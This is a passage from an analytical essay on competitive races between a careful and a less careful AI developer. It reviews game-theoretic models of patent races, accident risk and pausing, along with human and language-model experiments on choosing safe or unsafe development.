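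The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and technical workers in a survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. People also tend to judge AI by the tasks it helps them with, and human labor is only part of what research needs. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its computing power for research and development on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

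On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. In a note about the paper, published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

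Other figures show that AI does a rapidly growing share of the work, but they don't measure how much it speeds the work up. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, AI tends to write a lot of code, and more code is not necessarily better.

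Research decisions are a more relevant measure. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is useful progress in the part of research where people still expected to have an advantage, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model.

OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. The share of its research computing power that went to AI coding rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing a day in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using their best model for weeks before anyone outside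 could. Companies are unlikely to spend this much on tools they think are useless, though competition might lead them to spend before they know whether the tools help.

Better algorithms also don't help a developer that lacks the computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements work best in very large training runs. In an extreme version they describe, improvements beyond a certain point do nothing until the developer trains on more chips. A leader with brilliant automated researchers but a fixed number of chips would then stop pulling away, and a follower with more chips could make better use of the leader's discoveries once they leaked.

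Even a strong feedback loop helps C stay ahead only while R has to rely on weaker AI. The companies that build these systems also sell them, and R's engineers can use a good coding tool as well as C's can. C could keep its best model for its own researchers, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for its next data center, while R went on selling.

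## How rivals respond to being ahead or behind

So far R has kept the same speed whether it was ahead or behind, but real developers watch each other and respond. A company that sees no chance of winning may stop spending, and one that sees a small chance may spend more or drop some of its safety checks. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes nearly the whole reward.

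### How a tiny lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when two firms would compete hard for a patent and when one would pursue it unopposed. In the simplest model, a firm pays costs at a fixed rate while it stays in the race, and its chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to make a profit, but if both stay until the end, both can expect a loss. If one firm starts earlier, the other quits at once, however small the head start.

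At some level of experience, a firm can expect a profit from staying to the end even if its rival stays too. The earlier starter reaches that level first, and from then on it has no reason to quit. The later firm can foresee that it would have to quit at that point and lose everything it had spent, so it does better to quit immediately. This holds even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favorite.

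In this theory, the firm that is "behind" is the one with the longer expected time to the discovery if both spend the same amount, and it may have the better technology. In the running example with exponential growth, C starts with better technology. If the finish line is at 100 times C's starting level, C is the favorite and R should quit. If it is at 1,000 times, R wins, so R is the favorite from the first day and C should quit. A small lead therefore discourages R only if C can hold it to the end.

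The argument also needs a race that cannot pay for two. If both firms can expect a profit even when neither quits, both stay.

### A race in steps

Another of the 1983 models shows what the leader gains when its rival quits. A firm has to complete a fixed number of steps to win. Each month it can stand still for free, take one step at a low cost, or take two steps at more than twice that cost. It chooses without knowing the other firm's choice for that month. If both finish in the same month, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

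Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The careful developer, C, has three steps left and its rival, R, has five. If R sprints while C takes a single step, R will have three left and C two, so R will still trail by one.

That position is worth nothing to R, as the end of the race shows. Suppose C has one step left and R has two. If C takes one step, R can sprint, tie, and win half the time, for an average gain of 10 − 3 = 7. If C sprints, R can't catch up and loses 3 by trying. C can't settle on either choice. If C never sprinted, R always would. If C always sprinted, R would always quit, and C could then save money by slowing down. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with C sprinting 70% of the time and R quitting 80% of the time. R then gains zero on average whether it sprints or quits.

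Being one step behind is also worth nothing at earlier points in this race. If R is two steps behind, it would have to spend 3 to reach a position worth nothing, so it quits. C can then finish at the cheaper pace, spending 3 over three months instead of 6 over two. A careful developer could use the extra month for tests.

C can slow down but can't stop, because if it paused for one month while R sprinted, they would be level. R also stays out of the race only because C could sprint if R came back, and safety rules that forbade C to sprint would remove that threat. If we change the model to include such rules, C needs three months for its three steps, and in that time R can cover six steps, one more than it needs. R then wins on the tie-break, spending 9 for a prize of 20.

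Harris and Vickers (1985) likewise found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if it affects the winner at all. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. C's care makes it less efficient, but C could still be the stronger player if it values winning more than R does.

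### What keeps a follower in the race

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging, and one way it can happen is through a lucky discovery. In their two-stage model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. If the leader has a 6% chance of making the preliminary invention each month and the follower has a 5% chance, the follower will make it first about 45% of the time. The former leader may then be the one to quit. Both firms can therefore have reason to compete in the first stage, even though they would lose money if both continued to the end.

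Hidden progress has a similar effect. In the step race, R has some chance when it is one step behind because C learns of a sprint only after it has happened. As Fudenberg and colleagues shorten this delay, a smaller lead is enough to make R quit, until R competes only when the two are level. With a more valuable prize, by contrast, a follower that is one step behind stays in the race longer and is more likely to take the lead.

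In other models, the follower stays in the race but tries less hard. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which both luck and the competitors' responses affect progress. In that model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) has the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

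This discouragement would help C much as feedback does. If being ahead led C to put in 10% more effort than R, and speed were proportional to effort, that would cancel a 10% speed penalty. But C would have to put the extra effort into going faster. The race is also most intense when the two are close, so a developer only slightly ahead gets little of the freedom that C had in the step race.

### Knowing the rival's position

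*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines how knowledge of a rival's position affects safety. In its model, each of two parties receives a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A party's performance is its capability minus its safety. The better performer is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely.

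The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its technology works. If the technology fails, the disaster leaves both parties with nothing. A second parameter, enmity, describes how much each party minds losing. When enmity is 0, a party values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when enmity is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

The draft compares three conditions. Under public information, each party knows its own capability and its rival's. Under private information, each knows only its own. Under no information, neither knows even its own.

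Public information has a simple solution when the race is perfectly decisive, so that the better performer always wins:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

follower's safety = (1 − enmity) × lead / enmity, while the lead is smaller than enmity

With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.05. The difference equals the lead, so the leader has used its whole advantage on safety and is only barely in front. If its lead were 0.1, it would choose a safety level of 0.11 and cause a disaster 89% of the time. A C that is slightly ahead of a rival it can see is in nearly the worst position in the model, because it can take very little care without losing its lead.

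With private information, a more capable party takes more care and a less capable one takes less, but neither can tell whether the race is close. With no information, neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. If the race is perfectly decisive, capabilities range from 0 to 1.6 and enmity is 0.9, the formulas put the probability of disaster at 11% with no information, 44% with private information and 46% with public information.

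In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public information was often the most dangerous condition. Emery and colleagues show that this depends on the race being decisive enough. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous than private only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a party whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, parties that know they are far apart stop cutting corners because doing so would hardly change the result, while parties that don't know how far apart they are have less reason to stop.

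If that is right, showing R a large lead would calm the race, while showing it a small lead would make it more reckless. The numbers are weak evidence, though, because each party chooses only once, nothing compounds, and neither is faster than the other. The no-information condition is also unrealistic, because AI developers can test their own systems.

### People in a model race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people respond to being ahead or behind. The researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. The game was a simplified version of one that Han and others had studied mathematically.

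In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount in experimental currency units (ECUs), 100 of which were worth £2:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 ECUs, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

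The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups, and their appetite for risk did not significantly predict how they played.

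The share was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum of 10%. The researchers added that group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members were also more often South African (69%, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups). The differences between the groups were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

The findings about being ahead or behind come from exploratory analysis done after the predictions failed. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely. If both players had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, enough to reduce a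 50% chance to 43%.

The result on position is fragile, and the paper's title overstates it. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. It also reverses if the player chose unsafe in the previous round, when being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, neither position nor the rival's last move quite reached significance. An unsafe choice also moves a player forward, so reckless players tend to be ahead for that reason alone.

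The copying matters more to C, since it appeared in more of the analyses. If R tends to match C's last move, C's care could make R more careful too and reduce the speed penalty. But the experiment can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was lowest for GPT-5-nano (17%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and highest for three Gemini models (73% to 83%). Humans chose unsafely 56% of the time.

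The effect of being ahead or behind depended on the model and the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt told it to play a risk-seeking executive, it chose the unsafe option 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this was because reckless players had already moved to the front. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time in any position.

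It isn't clear how well the models followed the race. In a separate test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The results are weak evidence about how AI systems would compete and no evidence about how AI companies compete.

### Giving up or gambling

In the classic patent models, a follower quits or tries less hard, whereas followers in the experiment were, if anything, more reckless. Much of this difference comes from what the participants could choose. They couldn't save money by leaving the race, because staying cost nothing and even the worst result in a round paid 0.6 ECUs. The researchers also measured how safely people played, while the patent models describe how much firms spend.

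The payoffs alone could make followers take more risks than leaders, even if followers had no fear of falling behind. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 ECUs more than a safe one, whatever the rival did, and only winners could suffer a setback. A player with no hope of winning therefore gave up 1.4 ECUs for nothing by playing safe. For a player on course to win a nine-round race, each unsafe choice raised the chance of losing everything by 1.1 percentage points if the maximum risk was 10%, and by 10 points if it was 90%. With about 115 ECUs at stake, that added risk cost roughly 1.3 ECUs on average in the first case and 11.5 in the second.

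A real rival's losses from an accident might differ from those in the model. A company that causes an accident can lose money and customers even if it is in second place.

The same follower can also show both kinds of behavior, depending on how far behind it is. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), two competitors each choose between steady progress and a risky approach. The one in front has a constant chance of winning at any moment. If both play it safe, the gap never changes, and the follower pays to stay in the race and gains nothing. So a follower that stays in always gambles, even if the risky approach is slower on average. Once it is too far behind, it quits.

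How far R can fall behind before quitting depends on the prize and on how much the results of the gamble vary. Suppose somebody wins after 20 months on average. The risky approach is no faster on average than the steady one, but after a month its results typically differ from the average by about a month's progress. If the prize is worth less than about 2.3 times what R would spend by staying until somebody wins, a three-month deficit makes R quit. If the prize is worth ten times that amount, R keeps gambling until it is more than seven months behind. Halving the variation cuts this limit to under four months. With no variation, any deficit makes R quit, as in the 1983 model.

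Quitting therefore depends on the assumption that a follower can't catch up through luck, secrecy or risk-taking. That is doubtful in AI, so C shouldn't count on R giving up. A breakthrough or a leaked method can move a company forward suddenly, and many people expect the prize to be enormous. A company in second place also has customers. When Liu extends the model so that the loser gets something too, a competitor can stay in the race forever if what it expects to receive covers its costs.

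Liu's gamble is technical, such as trying an unproven research method, and need not be dangerous. Dropping safeguards gives R a more predictable gain in speed. If the risky approach is moderately faster on average, Liu's leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to drive the follower out. A careful developer might therefore take its biggest risks when its lead becomes comfortable.

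If growth accelerates, R has to act early. In the running example with *b* at 0.5, R could stop C from pulling away by dropping enough safeguards at the start to be 30% faster at equal capability, rather than 10%. If it waited six months, it would have to be 51% faster, and after nine months about twice as fast. In the experiment, the unsafe choice was 50% faster than the safe one, a figure the researchers chose for the game. If dropping its safeguards made R that much faster than C at equal capability, it would have almost six months to drop them.

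## Accidents and who suffers them

So far, R's lower standards have affected only its speed, but they also make an accident more likely. If R runs a 5% risk in each of ten generations of the technology, its chance of getting through all ten without an accident is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has an accident in about 40% of races. If an accident harms only the developer that has it, C wins those races even from behind, provided it has no accident of its own, but if the harm is shared, both lose.

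### What R's accident is worth to C

Suppose C runs a 4% risk of an accident in each generation, which compounds to 34% over ten. The table assumes that the two parties' accidents are independent and that both attempt all ten generations. The party "ahead" is the one that would finish first if neither had an accident.

| | C wins | R wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accidents, R ahead | 27% | 60% | 13% |
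| Private accidents, C ahead | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| Shared accidents, R ahead | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Shared accidents, C ahead | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Even with private accidents, C does much better in front. If it took perfect care and fell behind, it would win only the 40% of races in which R has an accident. If it stayed ahead by taking the same risks as R, it would win 60%. Giving up the lead for perfect care therefore improves C's chances only if R is more likely than not to have an accident, which requires R's risk to exceed 6.7% per generation.

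C's 27% chance of winning from behind also depends on the accidents being independent. AI developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw might cause accidents for both C and R. If C had accidents only in races where R had one too, that chance would fall to about 7%.

With shared accidents, perfect care by C would lower the chance that nobody wins from 60% to 40%. The remaining risk comes from R, so C can reduce it only by stopping R, as Karnofsky's idea of containment requires. If C finishes while R has two generations left to build, and then prevents R from building them, R's risk falls from 40% to 34%.

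Whether an accident is shared depends partly on how other people react to it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a disaster might hurt all firms equally if it led to a complete ban on the technology. Such a ban could end the race for C even if the accident destroyed only R's laboratory. For the developers, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to a private accident, because it delayed OpenAI and left its rivals in the race. It also harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't competing with any of them.

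### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which taking risks can make up for a lack of skill. Emery and colleagues later based their model of information in races on it. In both models, performance is capability minus safety, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works. If it fails, everyone gets nothing. The 2013 model allows more than two teams, and each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The best performer always wins, and losing teams can't cause a disaster because they never finish.

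A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to each of the other teams. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity, up to 1.

The leader can raise its safety level only until the runner-up would gain by overtaking. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up has to go just below 0.2 to win, so winning is worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win at just under 0.3, which is worth more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win.

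In this example the leader wins, but causes a disaster 60% of the time. The risk would be 80% if its lead were only 0.1, or if the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

The formula includes only the closest rival, but if more teams draw their capabilities from the same range, the best two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is μ / (number of teams + 1), so when μ is 1, it shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. The next table gives the average chance of a disaster when μ is 1.

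| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

Doubling μ, which makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking, has the same effect as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, because it depends mostly on the technology, but could reduce enmity by building trust or merging projects.

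Bova and colleagues proposed that every firm promise to give part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Each firm then has less to gain from winning itself, because a rival's win would also fund causes it values. If enmity is 0.9 and firms pledge half the prize to causes they value 80% as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls to 0.5. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 can then raise its safety from 0.11 to 0.20. For this to work, the firms have to believe that a winner with extraordinary power would keep its promise.

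Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In this model, a team is careful only because its position allows it to be. C would behave exactly like R if they swapped positions. The model also covers the case where C insists on a safety level and R knows it, although the paper doesn't work through it. Suppose C is ahead by 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and C announces that it will be completely safe whatever happens. R can then win with a safety level just under 0.9, and has no reason to go lower. C loses the race, but the chance of a disaster is about 10% and the outcome is worth 0.45 to C. If C had stayed in front by cutting its own safety, the chance of a disaster would have been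 80% and the outcome would have been worth 0.2 to C.

This works only if R believes C won't lower its safety again. If C could do so secretly, it would, and R would have to respond. It also works only if C is R's closest rival. If a third team as capable as R were willing to accept lower safety, R would be racing that team instead.

### When the careless pay for their own accidents

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes private accidents in its main model. The experiment on people in a model race used a simplified version of that model. In both, unsafe development is faster, and a player's risk of losing everything rises with the share of rounds in which they have been unsafe. In the experiment, the race ends at random and only the winner can have an accident. In the main model, the race ends when a player completes a certain number of steps, and any unsafe player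 can have an accident. Safe development costs money, the players share some income from the market every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. They asked which behavior would spread and whether that behavior would earn players the most on average.

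In a short race, the prize dwarfs everything else. Everyone does better if everyone is safe when

accident risk > 1 − 1 / speed

where "speed" is the unsafe player's speed divided by the safe player's. This is because the model counts earnings per round. If unsafe players are 10% faster, they reach the prize 10% sooner, and that makes it 10% more valuable to them. If reaching the prize early had no value in itself, any accident risk at all would make safety better for everyone.

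Safe behavior spreads only under a much stricter condition:

accident risk > 1 − 1 / (3 × speed)

The 3 comes from adding up what each type of player earns against both types. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player that has no accident gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total.

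| Accident risk if R is 10% faster | Accident risk if R is 50% faster | Best for the players | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 9% to 70% | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 70% | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

R's 40% risk over ten generations falls in the middle row. Both developers would do better if both were careful, yet carelessness spreads because a careful developer that meets a careless one loses the prize. With more competitors, this happens over a wider range of risks. With five developers and careless ones 50% faster, careful behavior spreads only if the accident risk is above 94%, since even one careless developer will beat all the careful ones.

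The model leaves out C's main advantage from private accidents. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the model's payoffs, in which a safe player facing an unsafe one gets only the income from each round. If the unsafe player has an accident, nobody gets the prize. A simple correction is to treat accidents as independent and, when only one player has an accident, give the prize to the other player. With this change, if R is 10% faster, the middle zone shrinks from 9–70% to about 30–49%. R's 40% is still inside it, but C is much closer to being able to compete.

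The missing prize also explains why Han and colleagues found little difference between private and shared accidents in short races. When they let an unsafe player's accident destroy the safe player's earnings as well, the safe player had only its small income from each round to lose. It would have had much more to lose if it could have inherited the prize.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. In the main example, two players split a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each player 1. Two safe players therefore earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe players earn 2 each. Unsafe development is better for the players unless the accident risk exceeds 50%, regardless of how fast they develop.

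Han and colleagues found that players who start safely and then copy their rivals have the advantage over always-unsafe players once the accident risk exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 50%, players are more careful than is good for their earnings, so the paper recommends encouraging them to take risks. The 25% figure is questionable because the payoff formula gives no accident risk to a player who copies an unsafe rival, even though that player is unsafe for nearly the whole race. If the formula included that risk, the threshold would be 50% and there would be no range in which players are too careful for their own earnings. The recommendation also doesn't account for people outside the race, because "social welfare" in the model means the average earnings of the players.

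Detecting unsafe play can protect careful players in a long race. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds and the offender earns nothing in the rounds where it is caught, an always-safe player has the advantage over an always-unsafe one, even with no accident risk. This would help the careful developer if customers could see what the rival was doing and would refuse to buy from it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the game on networks in which players compete only with their neighbors. Giving everyone the same number of neighbors made almost no difference. When a few players had many neighbors and most had few, unsafe behavior became less common in nearly all conditions. That may matter for an industry with a few dominant firms, but it doesn't help C in a race against R alone.

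### When an accident ends the race for everyone

The prospect of a worse disaster doesn't necessarily make developers slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hit every player, the loss appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. C and R face the same loss whichever of them deploys, so a larger loss gives neither a reason to wait.

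The expected losses from a disaster cancel only if both parties are equally dangerous. Suppose only the party that finishes first can cause the disaster, and the chance is 34% if C finishes first and 40% if R does. Suppose also that C's loss from the disaster would be 100 times the value of the prize. Finishing first would lower C's expected loss by nearly seven times the value of the prize. A larger disaster would give C a stronger reason to hurry, even if it cared nothing about winning. This is Karnofsky's inaction risk, and R could persuade itself that it had the same reason to hurry if it believed it was the careful one.

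*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

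The paper identifies a critical number of firms, below which each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

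A firm can have reason to join a race even when it would be far better off if nobody raced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 10 by winning the prize. If it stays out, its rivals have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the chance rises to 31%, but it wins the prize in a fifth of the races that end safely. This lowers its expected loss to about 29.6, so it joins.

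Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above the critical size. In a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because it has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Above the critical size, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

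*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure what makes developers race. It extends the scenario from Gan's paper on how a single developer divides its compute. Three labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research, with 5% fixed for safety and the rest going to customers. They start with AI that can automate the engineering in AI research and finish with AI that is better than the top human experts in every field. With 50% of compute on research, this takes 18 months and again carries a 75% chance of catastrophe; both figures are from the AI Futures Project. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's potential gains.

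Delay makes the labs safer because safety knowledge builds up over time. At the assumed rate, each extra month of safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability by about 8%. But delay also means another month of operating dangerous systems. The model calculates how much a month of delay would reduce the total hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) and compares this with the reduction a lab would demand before agreeing to wait.

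If the labs chose a common pace to maximize their joint gains, they would accept another month's delay for a hazard reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing against two others demands 8.3. Gan divides this into three parts:

- 0.25 because every lab prefers to receive its gains sooner.
- 0.50 because each lab counts only its own losses from the danger it creates, a third of the total.
- 7.5 because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

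The next table shows what happens if one of the last two parts disappears, or both.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the harm it causes | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common pace | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace if it is done first, but only the last 39% if the labs already count all the harm they cause. The average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and failing to count the harm to others becomes the larger cause of the gap.

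Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research, then set the prize's influence at 7.5 to make that their best choice. The figure therefore isn't an estimate of how much real labs want to win, and a different assumption about how fast labs race would change it. The tiny research shares also depend on compute doubling every six months, which lets the labs finish eventually even if they spend almost none of it on research.

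Being first helps a lab in this model but doesn't guarantee it the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so C's three-month lead multiplies them by only about 1.25. Against R alone, C would win the prize 56% of the time. If a head start counted for twice as much, the labs would put all the compute they could into research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81%.

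The careful lab can reduce the danger only partly on its own. If one of the three labs slows to the common pace, the other two cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. By the paper's formulas, the careful lab would finish four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

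UChicago Harris is more hopeful about restraint, reporting that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. The results differ partly because, in Gan's analysis, the rivals' response depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. With three labs and the assumed prize, the others keep the same pace if one shows slight restraint. With more labs or a smaller prize, they would speed up. With only two labs, the rival always slows down a little, so R would become somewhat more careful if C did.

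Safety spending also has a limited effect while labs race. If every lab had to raise it from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs would increase research from 50% to 75%, taking compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. If the labs kept to a common pace, the same spending would reduce it to 4%. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It asks for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

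Sharing discoveries would slow this race, though C can lose its lead by doing so. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would advance every lab's technology, so each would take into account all the danger it added. In the model, the labs then slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

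Both 2026 papers find that adding competitors makes a catastrophe more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, while in Gan each new lab brings its own compute. With two labs, research takes 11% of compute and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, research takes 95% and the chance is 81%. This comparison assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each lab added its own danger, the risk would still be higher with four labs than with two.

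### Who bears the harm

The four models differ in who can cause an accident as well as in who suffers from it.

| Model | Who can cause an accident | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner | Every team |
| Han and colleagues, main version | Any unsafe player | That player |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A firm that achieves AGI | Everyone, including firms that never raced |
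| Gan | Any lab, at any time during the race | Every lab |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, C can prevent R from causing a disaster by winning. In Gan's, R endangers C throughout the race, even if R never takes the lead. Which model is more realistic depends on when the technology becomes dangerous. If only the finished system can cause a catastrophe, a small lead may be enough to protect everyone. If systems are already dangerous during development, C has to finish before R has an accident and then stop R from continuing.

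In none of the four models can R destroy itself and leave the prize to C, so they all omit the circumstances in which care helps C most. If the main danger is private accidents, which hurt only the lab that causes them, the models understate C's prospects. But the labs' behavior might not change much. In Gan's model, a lab deciding whether to speed up weighs the danger from its own research against its own gains, and would make the same choice if its accidents hurt nobody else. R could run the same risks whether accidents were private or shared, but C would have a chance of outlasting R only if they were private.

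## Whether the careful actor can win by waiting

C can pause development at the level it has reached and use the time to make its systems safer. But R keeps working during the pause, and because R is faster, a one-month pause shortens C's lead by more than a month.

### The price of a pause

If C pauses for two months in the running example and R's growth rate stays constant, R makes as much progress as C would have made in 2.2 months, which cuts C's three-month lead to about 0.8 months. With exponential growth, R then overtakes C ten months after the pause began, compared with 30 months if C had never paused. With each further week of pausing, R overtakes C ten weeks sooner, and a pause of more than 2.7 months eliminates C's lead.

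With accelerating growth, C needs stronger feedback to stay ahead permanently. A three-month lead is enough if *b* is above about 0.18, but a 0.8-month lead requires *b* above about 0.69. The 0.69 figure is somewhat too high because it ignores how feedback holds R back while R is behind. If R also follows the growth rule during the pause, *b* only has to be above about 0.48.

C can pause for a fixed total time without losing. That time is about three and a half weeks if *b* is 0.25, seven weeks if *b* is 0.39 (the average that Chan and colleagues use), and nine weeks if *b* is 0.5. Under the growth rule, a pause delays everything C does afterward by the same amount whenever it happens, so C can save its pauses for the most dangerous stage.

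A late pause is very risky for C, though. At b = 0.5, C has three times R's capability after eight months. If C then pauses for two months, R cuts that ratio to about 1.25, and C would permanently lose the race if it paused for three more days.

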